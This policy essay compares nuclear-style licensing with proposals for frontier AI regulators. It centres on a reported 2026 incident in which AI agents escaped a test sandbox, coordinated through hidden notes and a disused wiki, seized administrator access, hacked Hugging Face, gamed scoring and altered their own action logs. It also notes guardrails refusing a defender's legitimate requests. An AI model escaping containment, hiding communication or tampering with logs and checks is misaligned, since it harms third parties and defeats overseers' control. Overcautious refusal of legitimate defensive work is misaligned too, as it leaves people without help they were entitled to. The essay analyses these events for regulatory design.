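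Nuclear regulators have trouble recruiting even without a pay gap this large. The ONR lists a lack of workforce capability among its strategic risks and has retention schemes for staff with scarce skills. At a hearing in May 2026, US senators questioned the NRC's commissioners about staff losses and whether a smaller agency could maintain its standards, according to Nuclear News' *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing* (2026). The NRC's 2027 budget request would reduce its staff by 7% and cut spending on recruitment.

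Governments have tried several remedies. The British institute adds a technical allowance to civil service salaries, so it can offer £145,000. Congress has exempted the main financial regulators from the ordinary federal pay scale, and in 2024 it gave the NRC more freedom to hire specialists and pay them bonuses.

If the hypothetical AI licensor had a budget of £180,000 per head and its other costs were in the same proportion as the ONR's, it could pay an average salary of only about £100,000. It could still pay some specialists more. An extra £200,000 each for 40 of them would cost £8 million, or 11% of its budget. That would not match what the companies pay in shares, but it might be enough for someone who already prefers public work. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

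Secondments let a regulator bring in experts without committing to a permanent salary. Under a 1970 law, American agencies can borrow staff from universities and some non-profit organisations for up to four years. Staff borrowed from AI companies would have more current knowledge, but they would be assessing a future employer or its competitors. A licensor could have them train its staff or design tests, but keep them from working on licence applications.

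Cooling-off periods restrict moves from the regulator to the companies it oversees. American law makes senior bank examiners wait one year after leaving before they can work for a bank they recently supervised. A longer ban would give stronger protection but could discourage people from joining the regulator. With only five licensees, a two-year ban from the whole industry would keep specialists out of most of the jobs they had trained for. The licensor could instead bar specialists only from companies whose cases they had handled, and pay part of their salary while the ban lasted.

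## Dividing safety, security and misuse oversight in a frontier AI licence

The mix of specialists a licensor needs depends on which activities require a licence and which harms the licensor has to prevent. In the nuclear industry the site largely determines both, because a reactor stays in one place and its operator needs permission to build, run and dismantle it. An AI company, by contrast, can train a model in one data centre, use it for research in another and sell access to it worldwide. A legislature has to choose which of these acts need permission and whether one body should oversee them all.

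### The acts that could need a licence

Smith proposed licences for the computing cluster, the training and the deployment of a model. The events of 2026 are a reason to also require licences for using a model inside the company before release and for holding a copy of its weights. The table includes the cluster in the training licence.

| Act | When the duties start | Main duties | Main concern |
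|---|---|---|---|
| Large training run | Before training, above a computing threshold | Notify the regulator, submit a safety case, stop at agreed points to test | Safety and security |
| Internal use | Before the model can run code or reach a network with little supervision | Contain the model, record what it does, report any loss of control | Safety |
| Release | Before customers get access | Allow independent tests, build safeguards, watch for abuse afterwards | Misuse and safety |
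| Holding weights | For as long as a copy exists | Limit and record access, vet staff, report theft, destroy old copies | Security |

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests introducing the duties for training runs in stages. At first, companies would only notify the government of a planned run. Later they would submit a safety case covering the capabilities they expect, their security and their plans for testing. Eventually a regulator might have to approve each run in advance, as regulators already do for rocket launches. Since the model would not exist yet, the regulator could not inspect it and could approve only the precautions.

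A regulator also has to find undeclared runs. Belfield describes a proposal for auditors to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in large data centres. A chip that fails to respond in time may be running undeclared work. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

Internal use is the hardest act to define, because every engineer who types a question into an unreleased model is using it. It may also be the act that most needs a licence. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) warn in *Catastrophic Liability* that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, including to develop the next ones, without outside regulators seeing any of it. A statute could exempt ordinary questions and cover only models that run code, reach a network or work for hours without a person checking.

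Smith also mentions a design in which a company needs a licence only to deploy a model, but must show when it applies that it trained the model safely. This would save the regulator a lot of work. But a company would have no reason to apply for a licence for a model it never meant to release, however dangerous that model was to test.

A licence to hold model weights would look most like a nuclear security licence. RAND has defined five levels of protection, the highest of which should withstand attacks by capable states. Belfield judged in 2024 that no company had reached the third, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. He expected companies to need help from intelligence agencies to reach the top levels, so a licensor that checked their work would have to handle secrets too.

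### How far the nuclear functions match

Preventing AI systems from malfunctioning or acting without authorisation is fairly similar to nuclear safety. Kierans and colleagues compare an AI system that escapes control to a reactor meltdown. They use civil nuclear power as their model because critics have pointed out that nuclear weapons, which are centrally controlled and physically limited, are a poor guide to AI. They accept that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear than those of a meltdown.

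The comparison with nuclear reactors fails in one important respect, because an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) may look for a way around whatever is blocking it, and reactor coolant does not. An AI safety inspector therefore has to think like a security inspector and treat the model itself as the possible intruder.

In AI, the equivalent of nuclear security is protecting model weights and computers against theft and sabotage. Both involve vetting staff, restricting access and testing the defences. However, the theft of weights is harder to notice than the theft of a fuel rod, because the thief can copy them and leave the original in place. The company may therefore not find out for months.

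Nuclear safeguards apply only partly to frontier AI. Inspectors can count uranium because each kilogram is in one place at a time, but they cannot tell from the known copies of a model whether others exist. Chips are easier to count than copies of a model, and Belfield suggests a registry that gives each advanced chip an identity and records its owner. Such a registry could show that a company had diverted a quarter of its chips from a declared data centre, but not what the company had trained on them.

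Radiation protection has no clear counterpart in frontier AI. The nearest equivalent to a dose limit would be a limit on everyday harm to users, such as a chatbot deepening a teenager's distress, but there is no unit for measuring that harm. Consumer and health regulators already deal with harms of this kind, and a frontier licence would add little.

Misuse by customers has no close counterpart either. Kierans and colleagues cite a rule that makes nuclear operators liable for harm caused by others if the operator's security was inadequate, and argue that AI companies should likewise be responsible for misuse of their systems. But the nuclear rule covers people the operator failed to keep out, whereas customers have the AI company's permission to use its systems.

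The trade in radioactive sources is a better comparison. A company that supplies a source for cancer treatment has to check that the hospital holds a licence for it. An AI developer cannot check a licence for every chatbot user, but it could check one for each user of its most dangerous functions. OpenAI already runs a programme that gives approved security teams wider access to its models' hacking capabilities.

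### Where the functions conflict

In 2010 the International Nuclear Safety Group, which advises the IAEA, published a report on how safety and security affect each other at nuclear power plants. One of its examples is that barriers meant to delay intruders also delay workers in an emergency. This conflict is usually easy to solve at the design stage, for instance by letting the control room release the barrier, but expensive to solve once the barrier is built. Safety and security specialists therefore need to review plans for such barriers together.

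AI regulators would face a similar conflict over whether to publish a flaw. In July 2026 OpenAI found that its agents had broken into software it used, and it privately told the software's maker how they had done it. Keeping the flaw secret gives the maker time to prepare a fix before criminals learn of it. But other AI developers may be relying on the same software to contain their own models, and will keep doing so until someone warns them. A regulator could immediately tell licensed developers that this kind of containment had failed, and withhold the details until the fix was ready.

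Open weights create a different conflict. When a company publishes a model's weights, outside researchers can examine the model freely, and the weights no longer need protecting from theft. But criminals can remove the model's safeguards, and the company can never take it back. Keeping the weights closed avoids both problems as long as nobody steals them, but outsiders see only what the developer allows.

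Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, ran into this conflict while investigating the attack on it by OpenAI's agents. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*, safety guardrails on proprietary models blocked its requests for help, and it used a Chinese model for the analysis instead. The guardrails could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. A regulator concerned only with misuse might have counted those refusals as a success.

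Monitoring users conflicts with protecting their privacy. To catch a customer planning an attack, a developer has to scan conversations, including those of people who confide in a chatbot. The pressure to scan more is growing. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

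Scanning every user for signs of planned violence can produce far more false reports than correct ones. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning violence, and a scanner flags 99% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It would produce 99 correct reports and about 100,000 false ones, so roughly one report in 1,000 would be right. A regulator that people will blame for the next attack has a reason to accept the false reports, while a privacy regulator has a reason to reject them. These responsibilities should probably be split between two bodies, so that each has to state its reasons in public.

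### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse. It kept them in a sandbox, a test environment meant to have no access to the open internet. The fullest account is OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026, so the company selected most of the evidence, though outsiders examined part of it.

In May, agents in training started leaving notes for one another in an internal software store. By 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed the notes and the unauthorised access at about that time, but training continued.

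On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to agents taking a hacking test. The on-call responders advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity crashed the software store, and on 5 July staff discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, added restrictions, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for incident response had understood the significance of the notes.

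Agents reached the internet again on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July another alarm led OpenAI's staff to look more closely, and on 20 July the two companies realised they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI stopped the hacking tests that day and told the public on 21 July. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the unreleased research model that had done most of the damage.

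Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It says the tests exist to make models safer and have to run without the usual safeguards to show what a model can do. That is a fair reason to run them, but testing without those safeguards also calls for better containment. OpenAI has since promised stronger isolation and monitoring.

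The outside investigation was narrow. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises by three people from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). They established that about 700 agents took part in the attack, but the warnings in May and the decision of 27 June fell outside that period.

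### Who had to be told

It is doubtful whether any AI safety law required OpenAI to report the breach to a government. California's law gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The report does not go to the public, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the definition of a reportable incident that New York and Illinois share. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold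 and Llerena think this is arguable, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking and did not plan for an attack on a real company. They see the required link to catastrophe as the harder obstacle to treating the incident as reportable.

Their broader criticism is that a company must already know what an incident means before it has to file a report, although finding that out is the purpose of the report. They would require companies to report anything likely to teach the government something, such as an unexpected capability or a security failure, whether or not it caused harm.

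European law has a similar gap. The AI Act requires developers of the largest models to report serious incidents, and a code of practice that OpenAI has signed gives them five days to report cybersecurity breaches. But the duty applies to models on the market, as TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains, and the main model in this case was never for sale. The European Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use might count as placing a model on the market and that it would judge each incident separately. Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the law, objected that this did not give companies legal certainty.

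American officials responded with whatever powers they had. The White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July (Revell, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*, 2026). A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California sued on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

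### The same events under one regulator and under three

Suppose a licensing law in force in May had required developers to report within 24 hours whenever an agent reached the internet without permission, even if nobody was harmed. The table compares what happened with what a merged regulator could have done and what separate regulators for safety, security and misuse could have done.

| Question | What happened in 2026 | One merged regulator | Three separate regulators |
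|---|---|---|---|
| Who is told? | Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July; OpenAI also contacted law enforcement | One duty officer, by 27 May | Probably the security regulator first; the others hear if it passes the report on |
| Who can halt training? | OpenAI; ministers had no power designed for the purpose | The chief inspector | The safety regulator; the security regulator can close the test facility |
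| Who investigates? | OpenAI, with outsiders on its terms; state attorneys general later | One team with a right to all the records | Each for its own purpose, unless the statute names a leader |
| Who informs the public? | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | The regulator, once it has decided what to hold back | Any of the three, though the security regulator may object |

The alarm of 27 June illustrates the best argument for a merged regulator. It came from a cybersecurity tool, so OpenAI would probably have reported it to the security regulator, which would first have asked whether an outsider had broken in. Its officials might have closed the file once they learned that the activity came from OpenAI's own test, because nobody had stolen anything. The same answer would have worried a safety regulator much more. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company later concluded that the breach was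 as much a failure of alignment (training a model to behave as its developer intends) as of security. Nobody could have been sure of that on the day of the alarm.

A merged regulator would still have to get each report to the right team. Britain's nuclear safety and security teams still sometimes worked in isolation fifteen years after they were merged. Separate regulators could achieve much the same result as a merger with a shared reporting office that sends every report to all three.

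The power to halt would have mattered most between 5 and 7 July. OpenAI knew by then that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system, and it decided on its own that the tests could resume two days later. British nuclear licences let the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) require its consent before a reactor restarts after a maintenance shutdown. A similar condition in an AI licence would have made OpenAI explain its repairs to an outside inspector with no deadline to meet. The inspector might have accepted the explanation, since the agents' next route to the internet used a flaw nobody yet knew about. But an inspector who asked what the notes were for might have alerted OpenAI's leaders to them.

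A merged regulator would be more likely to let a dangerous test continue, because it would take only one inspector agreeing with OpenAI's on-call staff. With three regulators, each able to stop some part of the work, one cautious regulator would be enough to intervene, but developers would also face more unnecessary stops.

A halt need not cover every use of a model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released by late August, also took part in the attack. OpenAI later found that, in its test, models running with the public product's settings were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. If independent testers confirmed that figure, a regulator could suspend a licence for internal testing without cutting off customers. A single licence covering every stage would make that harder.

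Either kind of regulator could investigate more thoroughly than the three outsiders did. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar behaviour, and ideally to remove parts of that data and see whether the behaviour changes. OpenAI could refuse such a request from METR, but a regulator could revoke the licence of a company that refused. If the regulator had approved the restart, however, a different body should lead the investigation, as happens in aviation.

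Separate regulators are most likely to clash over when to tell the public about a problem, because one may want to wait until a flaw is fixed while another wants to warn other companies quickly. A single regulator with one chief could settle this quickly, but the public might never learn of the disagreement. The statute should therefore set a deadline for the regulator to publish at least the basic facts.

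Whether there is one regulator or three, they will miss a problem the developer has not noticed if they rely on the developer to report it. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents occupied a disused German-language wiki for two months and posted about 18,000 messages to one another. TNW reports that outside researchers discovered this, and that no monitoring by OpenAI or the authorities had caught it. Giving inspectors direct access to the company's logs would improve oversight more than choosing between one regulator and three.

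### Which differences between AI and reactors matter

Some differences between AI and nuclear power are reasons not to license AI at all, while others affect only how many regulators there should be or how fast they should work.

Having few companies to license is mostly an advantage. Belfield thought in 2024 that frontier regulation could concentrate on five to ten companies, and he noted that the supply chain for advanced chips was more concentrated than the one for nuclear equipment. A regulator can know so few licensees well, though it may also become too friendly with them or depend on their fees. The small number also favours a merged body, because three regulators with five licensees each would compete for the same few experts and have long periods with little to do.

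The ease of copying models is a more serious problem. When a nuclear regulator withdraws a licence, the operator shuts the reactor down and inspectors can see that it has stopped. If a company has already published its model's weights, or thieves have taken them, withdrawing the licence changes very little. This counts against licensing only the release of models, and in favour of licensing training and the holding of weights, because those are the last points at which a refusal works. It also favours joining oversight of safety and security, since a safety condition achieves little if someone can steal the model.

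Speed is the difference people mention most often. British regulators took from 2007 to 2012 to assess the EPR, the reactor design for Hinkley Point C, while AI companies may update a model every few weeks. But many updates are small, and Belfield observed in 2024 that the few companies capable of frontier training runs did them only once or twice a year.

British nuclear operators sort modifications to a plant by how much harm a mistake could do, and only the most serious need the ONR's agreement. An AI developer could likewise release routine updates on its own authority, but submit to the regulator any update that let the model work unsupervised for days. The speed of AI development is therefore an objection only to the timetables of nuclear regulation, provided someone checks that companies do not describe major changes as minor ones.

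The lack of settled measurements is probably the strongest objection to licensing itself. Engineers can calculate whether a pipe will withstand a given pressure, but an AI test score can be much less reliable, as the Hugging Face breach shows. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents had found a way to produce answers without solving the problems as intended. The agents then spent nearly all their effort on making the scoring system accept those answers, including a large project to alter the logs of their own actions. A regulator that licensed models based on such scores could approve a model because it was good at cheating.

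The objection is weaker for other conditions. An inspector can check fairly reliably who has access to the weights, whether a sandbox is connected to the internet and how long staff took to respond to an alarm. A cautious legislature could begin with licences for holding weights and for internal testing, which depend on facts like these. It could add a pass mark for release once evaluators agree on what to measure. Until then, the regulator would have to judge each release on several kinds of weak evidence and publish its reasoning.

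Foreign developers and open weights limit what one country's licence can achieve. A government can require a licence from any company that sells AI services to its residents, wherever the company is based, but it can do much less about a model that anyone can download. Hugging Face used a Chinese model during an emergency because other models refused to help, and someone with worse intentions could do the same.

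Belfield would address this with an agreement to control chips, under which countries could import the most advanced ones only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation. He admits that the plan would be much less appealing if developers could train frontier models with far less computing power or spread the work over many small sites. Without such an agreement, this difference is a strong argument against relying on licensing to prevent misuse, because misusers can choose the least regulated model. It is a much weaker argument against relying on licensing to prevent accidents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, belonged to an American company, and an American licence could have covered them.

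### The case for one body, and its limits

The test used earlier for merging nuclear functions supports combining oversight of AI safety and security. Both involve the same companies and data centres, and both need staff who can read an agent's logs. Their aims conflict often enough to need a single decision-maker. They also overlap more in AI than in a nuclear plant, because a sandbox has to withstand attacks from the model inside it as well as from outside.

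Oversight of misuse is better divided between the frontier AI regulator and other authorities. Before release, evaluators have to find out whether a model could help a customer make a biological weapon and whether its safeguards hold. They need the same access to the model as the evaluators who test whether it follows its developer's instructions, so both groups belong in the same body. After release, the work is mostly about people. It involves suspicious accounts, police requests and privacy complaints, and could cover hundreds of millions of users. The regulator could require developers to have a monitoring system, while the police and the data protection authority decided what the company could read and whom it should tell.

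A single body responsible for safety, security and misuse might neglect the work whose results are least visible. It could report that companies closed 10,000 abusive accounts in a year, but it could not count the AI agents that would have escaped without its inspections. Biber's argument about hard-to-measure goals suggests that it would shift money towards policing accounts. Another objection is that a merged body concentrates power. Its chief could halt a company's training, examine its secrets and restrict its products, and a minister who controlled the chief would gain all of those powers.

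Classified work is the hardest practical problem for a merged public regulator. Evaluators need secret information to judge whether a model's advice on nuclear weapons is correct, and security inspectors need to know how foreign intelligence services steal data. Smith notes that the US Department of Energy already has authority over nuclear weapons secrets, so it could test models for them more easily. A new regulator would need years to acquire vetted staff, secure rooms and the trust of the intelligence agencies.

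Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, oversees both safety and security, so its safety inspectors can find out quickly when a secret security measure affects their work. France keeps most security oversight outside its nuclear safety regulator, ASNR, which makes habits of secrecy less likely to spread to decisions the public should see.

A merged AI regulator could keep a small vetted unit that runs the classified tests and gives other officials only its conclusions. If the unit found that a model could correct errors in a weapon design, the officials deciding on the licence would learn that the model had failed and what safeguard would be enough, but not which errors the unit had used. The developer would need a way to contest the result, for example before a judge with security clearance. Otherwise, the regulator could refuse a licence for reasons that nobody outside could check.

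Secrecy can also stop one government from helping another. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict the sharing of companies' reports about their internal use of AI, because the federal government usually takes the lead on national security. They want confidentiality rules that protect trade secrets but let officials pass warnings to those who can act on them.

Wijk and colleagues stated on the first page of their outside report on the Hugging Face breach that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. A regulator could have a reviewer with security clearance attach the same kind of statement to every licensing decision that relied on secret evidence. The public would still not see the evidence, but would know whether an independent person thought the missing parts would change a reader's mind.

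## Existing AI oversight bodies and the regulators proposed for frontier AI

The AI Office of the European Commission, the European Union's executive, is the closest thing to an operating frontier AI regulator outside China. American and British proposals for a stronger body range from an industry association to a commission modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

### The European Commission's AI Office

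The European Commission set up the AI Office in early 2024 to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models that could pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of New York's threshold. Developers of these models must assess and reduce severe risks, test the models and protect them against theft.

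The Commission can now demand documents from a developer. If the documents leave doubts, the AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do so, and can require access to the source code. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. It can also order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

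Developers still do not need permission before a release, so these powers, though considerable, do not amount to licensing. A recall also cannot retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

The AI Office is not an independent regulator either. It belongs to the Commission's digital policy department, its director is an ordinary Commission official, and the EU budget pays for it. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments, so a French minister cannot order leniency towards a French developer. But the Commission also promotes European AI and is helping to fund large data centres for training models, and part of the AI Office's own job is to encourage companies to use AI. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, have to be separate from the promotion of nuclear power. The Commission negotiates the EU's trade agreements too, so an American threat of tariffs would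 reach the body that decides whether to fine an American developer.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord on AI with President Trump. It is voluntary and relies mostly on measures such as internal and external safety audits, though it leaves room for later regulation, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported. The public can hold the companies to the accord, but no official can refuse a release because a company has broken it. The Force does not change this, because a president cannot create a licensing power by appointing someone, and Clayton can use only the powers that existing law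 gives the government.

### Amodei's agency on the aviation model

The companies that would need licences have written some of the most detailed proposals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June 2026 that disclosure rules were no longer enough. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential but can kill many people if badly designed. He wants regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration.

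Under his plan, an outside tester would examine every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could then "block or deter" the release of a model with unacceptable risks, subject to protections against political favouritism.

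Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes this as an agency that could block a release from its first day. Anthropic's own detailed plan is less definite. Anthropic (2026), in its *Advanced AI Framework*, offers legislators a range of options and suggests that they could start with a lighter one. In the main option, an agency reviews the developer's reports and the outside evaluation, and can act if it finds one of four faults:

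- a required report or evaluation is missing;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could fine the company, bar it from further releases until it corrects the fault or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Legislators could limit these powers by making the agency sue for each penalty, or preventing it from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

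Under that last limit, the agency would have no grounds for stopping a release if a qualified evaluator with plenty of time concluded that the model was safe, even if the agency's engineers thought the evaluator had misread the biological weapons tests. Anthropic had good reason to worry about official discretion in the month when the Commerce Department restricted its models, but the limit would make the choice of evaluator almost as important as the choice of regulator. The framework suggests randomly assigning highly rated evaluators to developers, which would help. By October, Anthropic's draft bill was more cautious and required a court order to halt a model.

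Neither the essay nor the framework settles which agency would do this work, who would lead it or who would pay for it. Amodei thinks that AI may soon resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, and that stricter measures may then be needed.

### Hassabis, Google and the Bessent plan

In July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body that the industry would largely fund, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokers, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

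At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them to enter the American market, so the standards body would in effect issue licences. It could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry if the danger became serious enough.

Hassabis would define a frontier model by its scores on a set of benchmarks rather than by the computing power used to train it. This would catch a small but dangerous model that a computing threshold would miss. But nobody knows the scores until the model exists, so the body could not use them to require precautions before training. A developer might also have a reason to keep a score just below the cutoff, though Hassabis expects companies to want the prestige of being a "Frontier Lab".

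Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* had already proposed a similar organisation in June. One of its models is the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, an industry-funded body that sets standards for the electricity grid under a federal agency. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is helping to decide what counts as an AI problem as well as recommending rules. A body that looks only for catastrophic capabilities would have no reason to examine, say, a hiring system that rejects older applicants.

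Days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a frontier AI regulator on the FINRA model. The regulator would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises American financial markets. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan in July. The government has not published it, so press reports are the main evidence of its contents. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and usually an opponent of licensing, thought Hassabis's idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation, according to Fortune (2026).

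OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in June 2026, proposes a federal framework. Part of the framework would write recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). OpenAI would also build on the expertise of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Axios, Altman has also called for an American-led forum that would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply.

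### How FINRA works

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that makes binding rules for an industry under a public agency's supervision. Firms that trade securities for the American public generally have to join it. Membership works much like a licence, because a firm that FINRA expels loses most of its business.

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry (Thomas, 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). A public governor cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm. Member firms elect some of the industry governors, with separate seats for small, medium-sized and large firms, so the biggest brokers cannot fill all the seats.

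FINRA's staff draft a rule and its board approves it. FINRA then normally files it with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and decides whether to approve it. The SEC can also change or delete existing FINRA rules. An approved rule binds every member, including those that opposed it.

FINRA's examiners inspect firms and can bring charges. If a firm contests them, a panel hears the case and can impose a fine, a suspension or expulsion. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. FINRA handles most of the work, but the SEC, a government agency, can overrule it.

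The arrangement has weaknesses even in finance. FINRA and its predecessor repeatedly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm without finding the fraud he confessed to in 2008. A review FINRA commissioned in 2009 found that its examiners had missed opportunities to investigate. But the SEC had also examined the firm and missed the fraud, so the case does not show that a government body would have done better.

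### The case for copying FINRA

Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who once worked at the White House budget office, makes the most detailed case for a self-regulatory organisation for AI. He argues that a private body could hire engineers at about $1 million a year and write rules faster than a federal agency. Congress could in theory give a government regulator the same freedoms, but Thomas says it has only ever given them to self-regulatory organisations, which it has done repeatedly in fields from finance to horse racing. This is a little too strong, because Congress has exempted the main financial regulators from ordinary federal pay scales, though not by enough for them to pay $1 million.

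Thomas's other main argument is that the president could not remove the governors of a private body, because they are not federal officials. After *Slaughter*, a president can probably remove the leaders of any agency that supervises AI. Only the private body's own board could remove its governors, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. Each new independent governor would need majority support from both groups, which should exclude candidates who were too close to the companies and those the companies could not respect.

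Thomas's funding rule also differs from FINRA's. Companies that sell computing power would pay an assessment and pass the cost on to their customers. No single developer could then threaten the body's budget by leaving, and the use of foreign models on American computers would also bring in money. The law would set upper and lower limits on the assessment.

Thomas expects the body to enforce its rules because every developer would like its rivals to face inspections. This is plausible when a rule affects one company more than another. But all the developers may want a lenient rule on something expensive, such as how long a model must spend in testing, and a handful of companies can agree more easily than thousands of brokers can. To address this, he proposes a supervising agency that could demand a rule by a deadline, write one itself if the body failed to respond adequately, and punish companies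 directly.

The supervisor's powers also weaken the argument about dismissal, because a president who could not remove the governors could still tell the supervisor to reject their rules or refuse their budget. The governors' own position may also be less secure than Thomas hopes. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors, is a private corporation in form, but the SEC appoints its members. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated those members as federal officers and struck down part of their protection from dismissal. Thomas suggests that Congress could name the first independent governors of an AI body or let a committee that included the supervisor choose them. The more the government is involved in choosing them, the stronger the argument that they are federal officers too.

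Courts may also limit a private body's power to block a model's release. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court thought the firm would probably succeed in arguing that a private body may not put a competitor out of business without government review. A developer whose model failed a test would probably make the same argument. Congress could avoid the problem by having the private body recommend a refusal and a government official decide within a few days, but that would make the official the licensor.

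### Secret findings and foreign governments

Financial examiners look at trading records, which rarely matter to a country's defence. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, point out that no FINRA examination has produced findings that were themselves a national security asset. An AI oversight body would soon produce such findings. If it found that a model could break into a type of software used by power stations, an attacker could use its report to work out where to start. Its access to every company's unreleased models would also make it one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

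They warn that if the body worked too closely with intelligence agencies, it could become part of the intelligence system without that system's protections. If it kept its distance, it might leave dangerous capabilities unexamined, and the United States could learn about them from an adversary. Thomas accepts that the SEC lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to evaluate models for cyber and biological threats. He would instead build a new supervisor in the Commerce Department from part of CAISI. Hassabis would have the standards body test models with federal agencies and the national laboratories, which already have cleared staff and secure buildings.

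The objection about legitimacy is harder to answer. Allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo may be reluctant to accept an American body funded by American companies as the judge of international standards. Thomas's version would make this worse, because foreign developers would have to follow the rules without a vote or a seat on the board. He defends this by comparing them to foreign companies that list in New York under rules they did not write. That comparison works for entry to the American market, but it gives a European government no reason to trust the body's approval of a model used in a European hospital.

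Google's long-term proposal is reciprocity, under which each country would test its own companies' models and recognise other countries' approvals. Countries treat one another's aircraft certificates similarly. Reciprocity depends on every partner having a competent regulator, and other countries' aviation authorities trusted American certification less after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

### Proposals for a government regulator

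Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who ran President Obama's White House office for reviewing regulations, proposes a public commission for AI in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026). He suggests five members, because a group deliberates more and includes more points of view than a single head. The commission could investigate, make rules, demand reports, fine companies and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. A court could review its penalties and rules, and probably its emergency orders.

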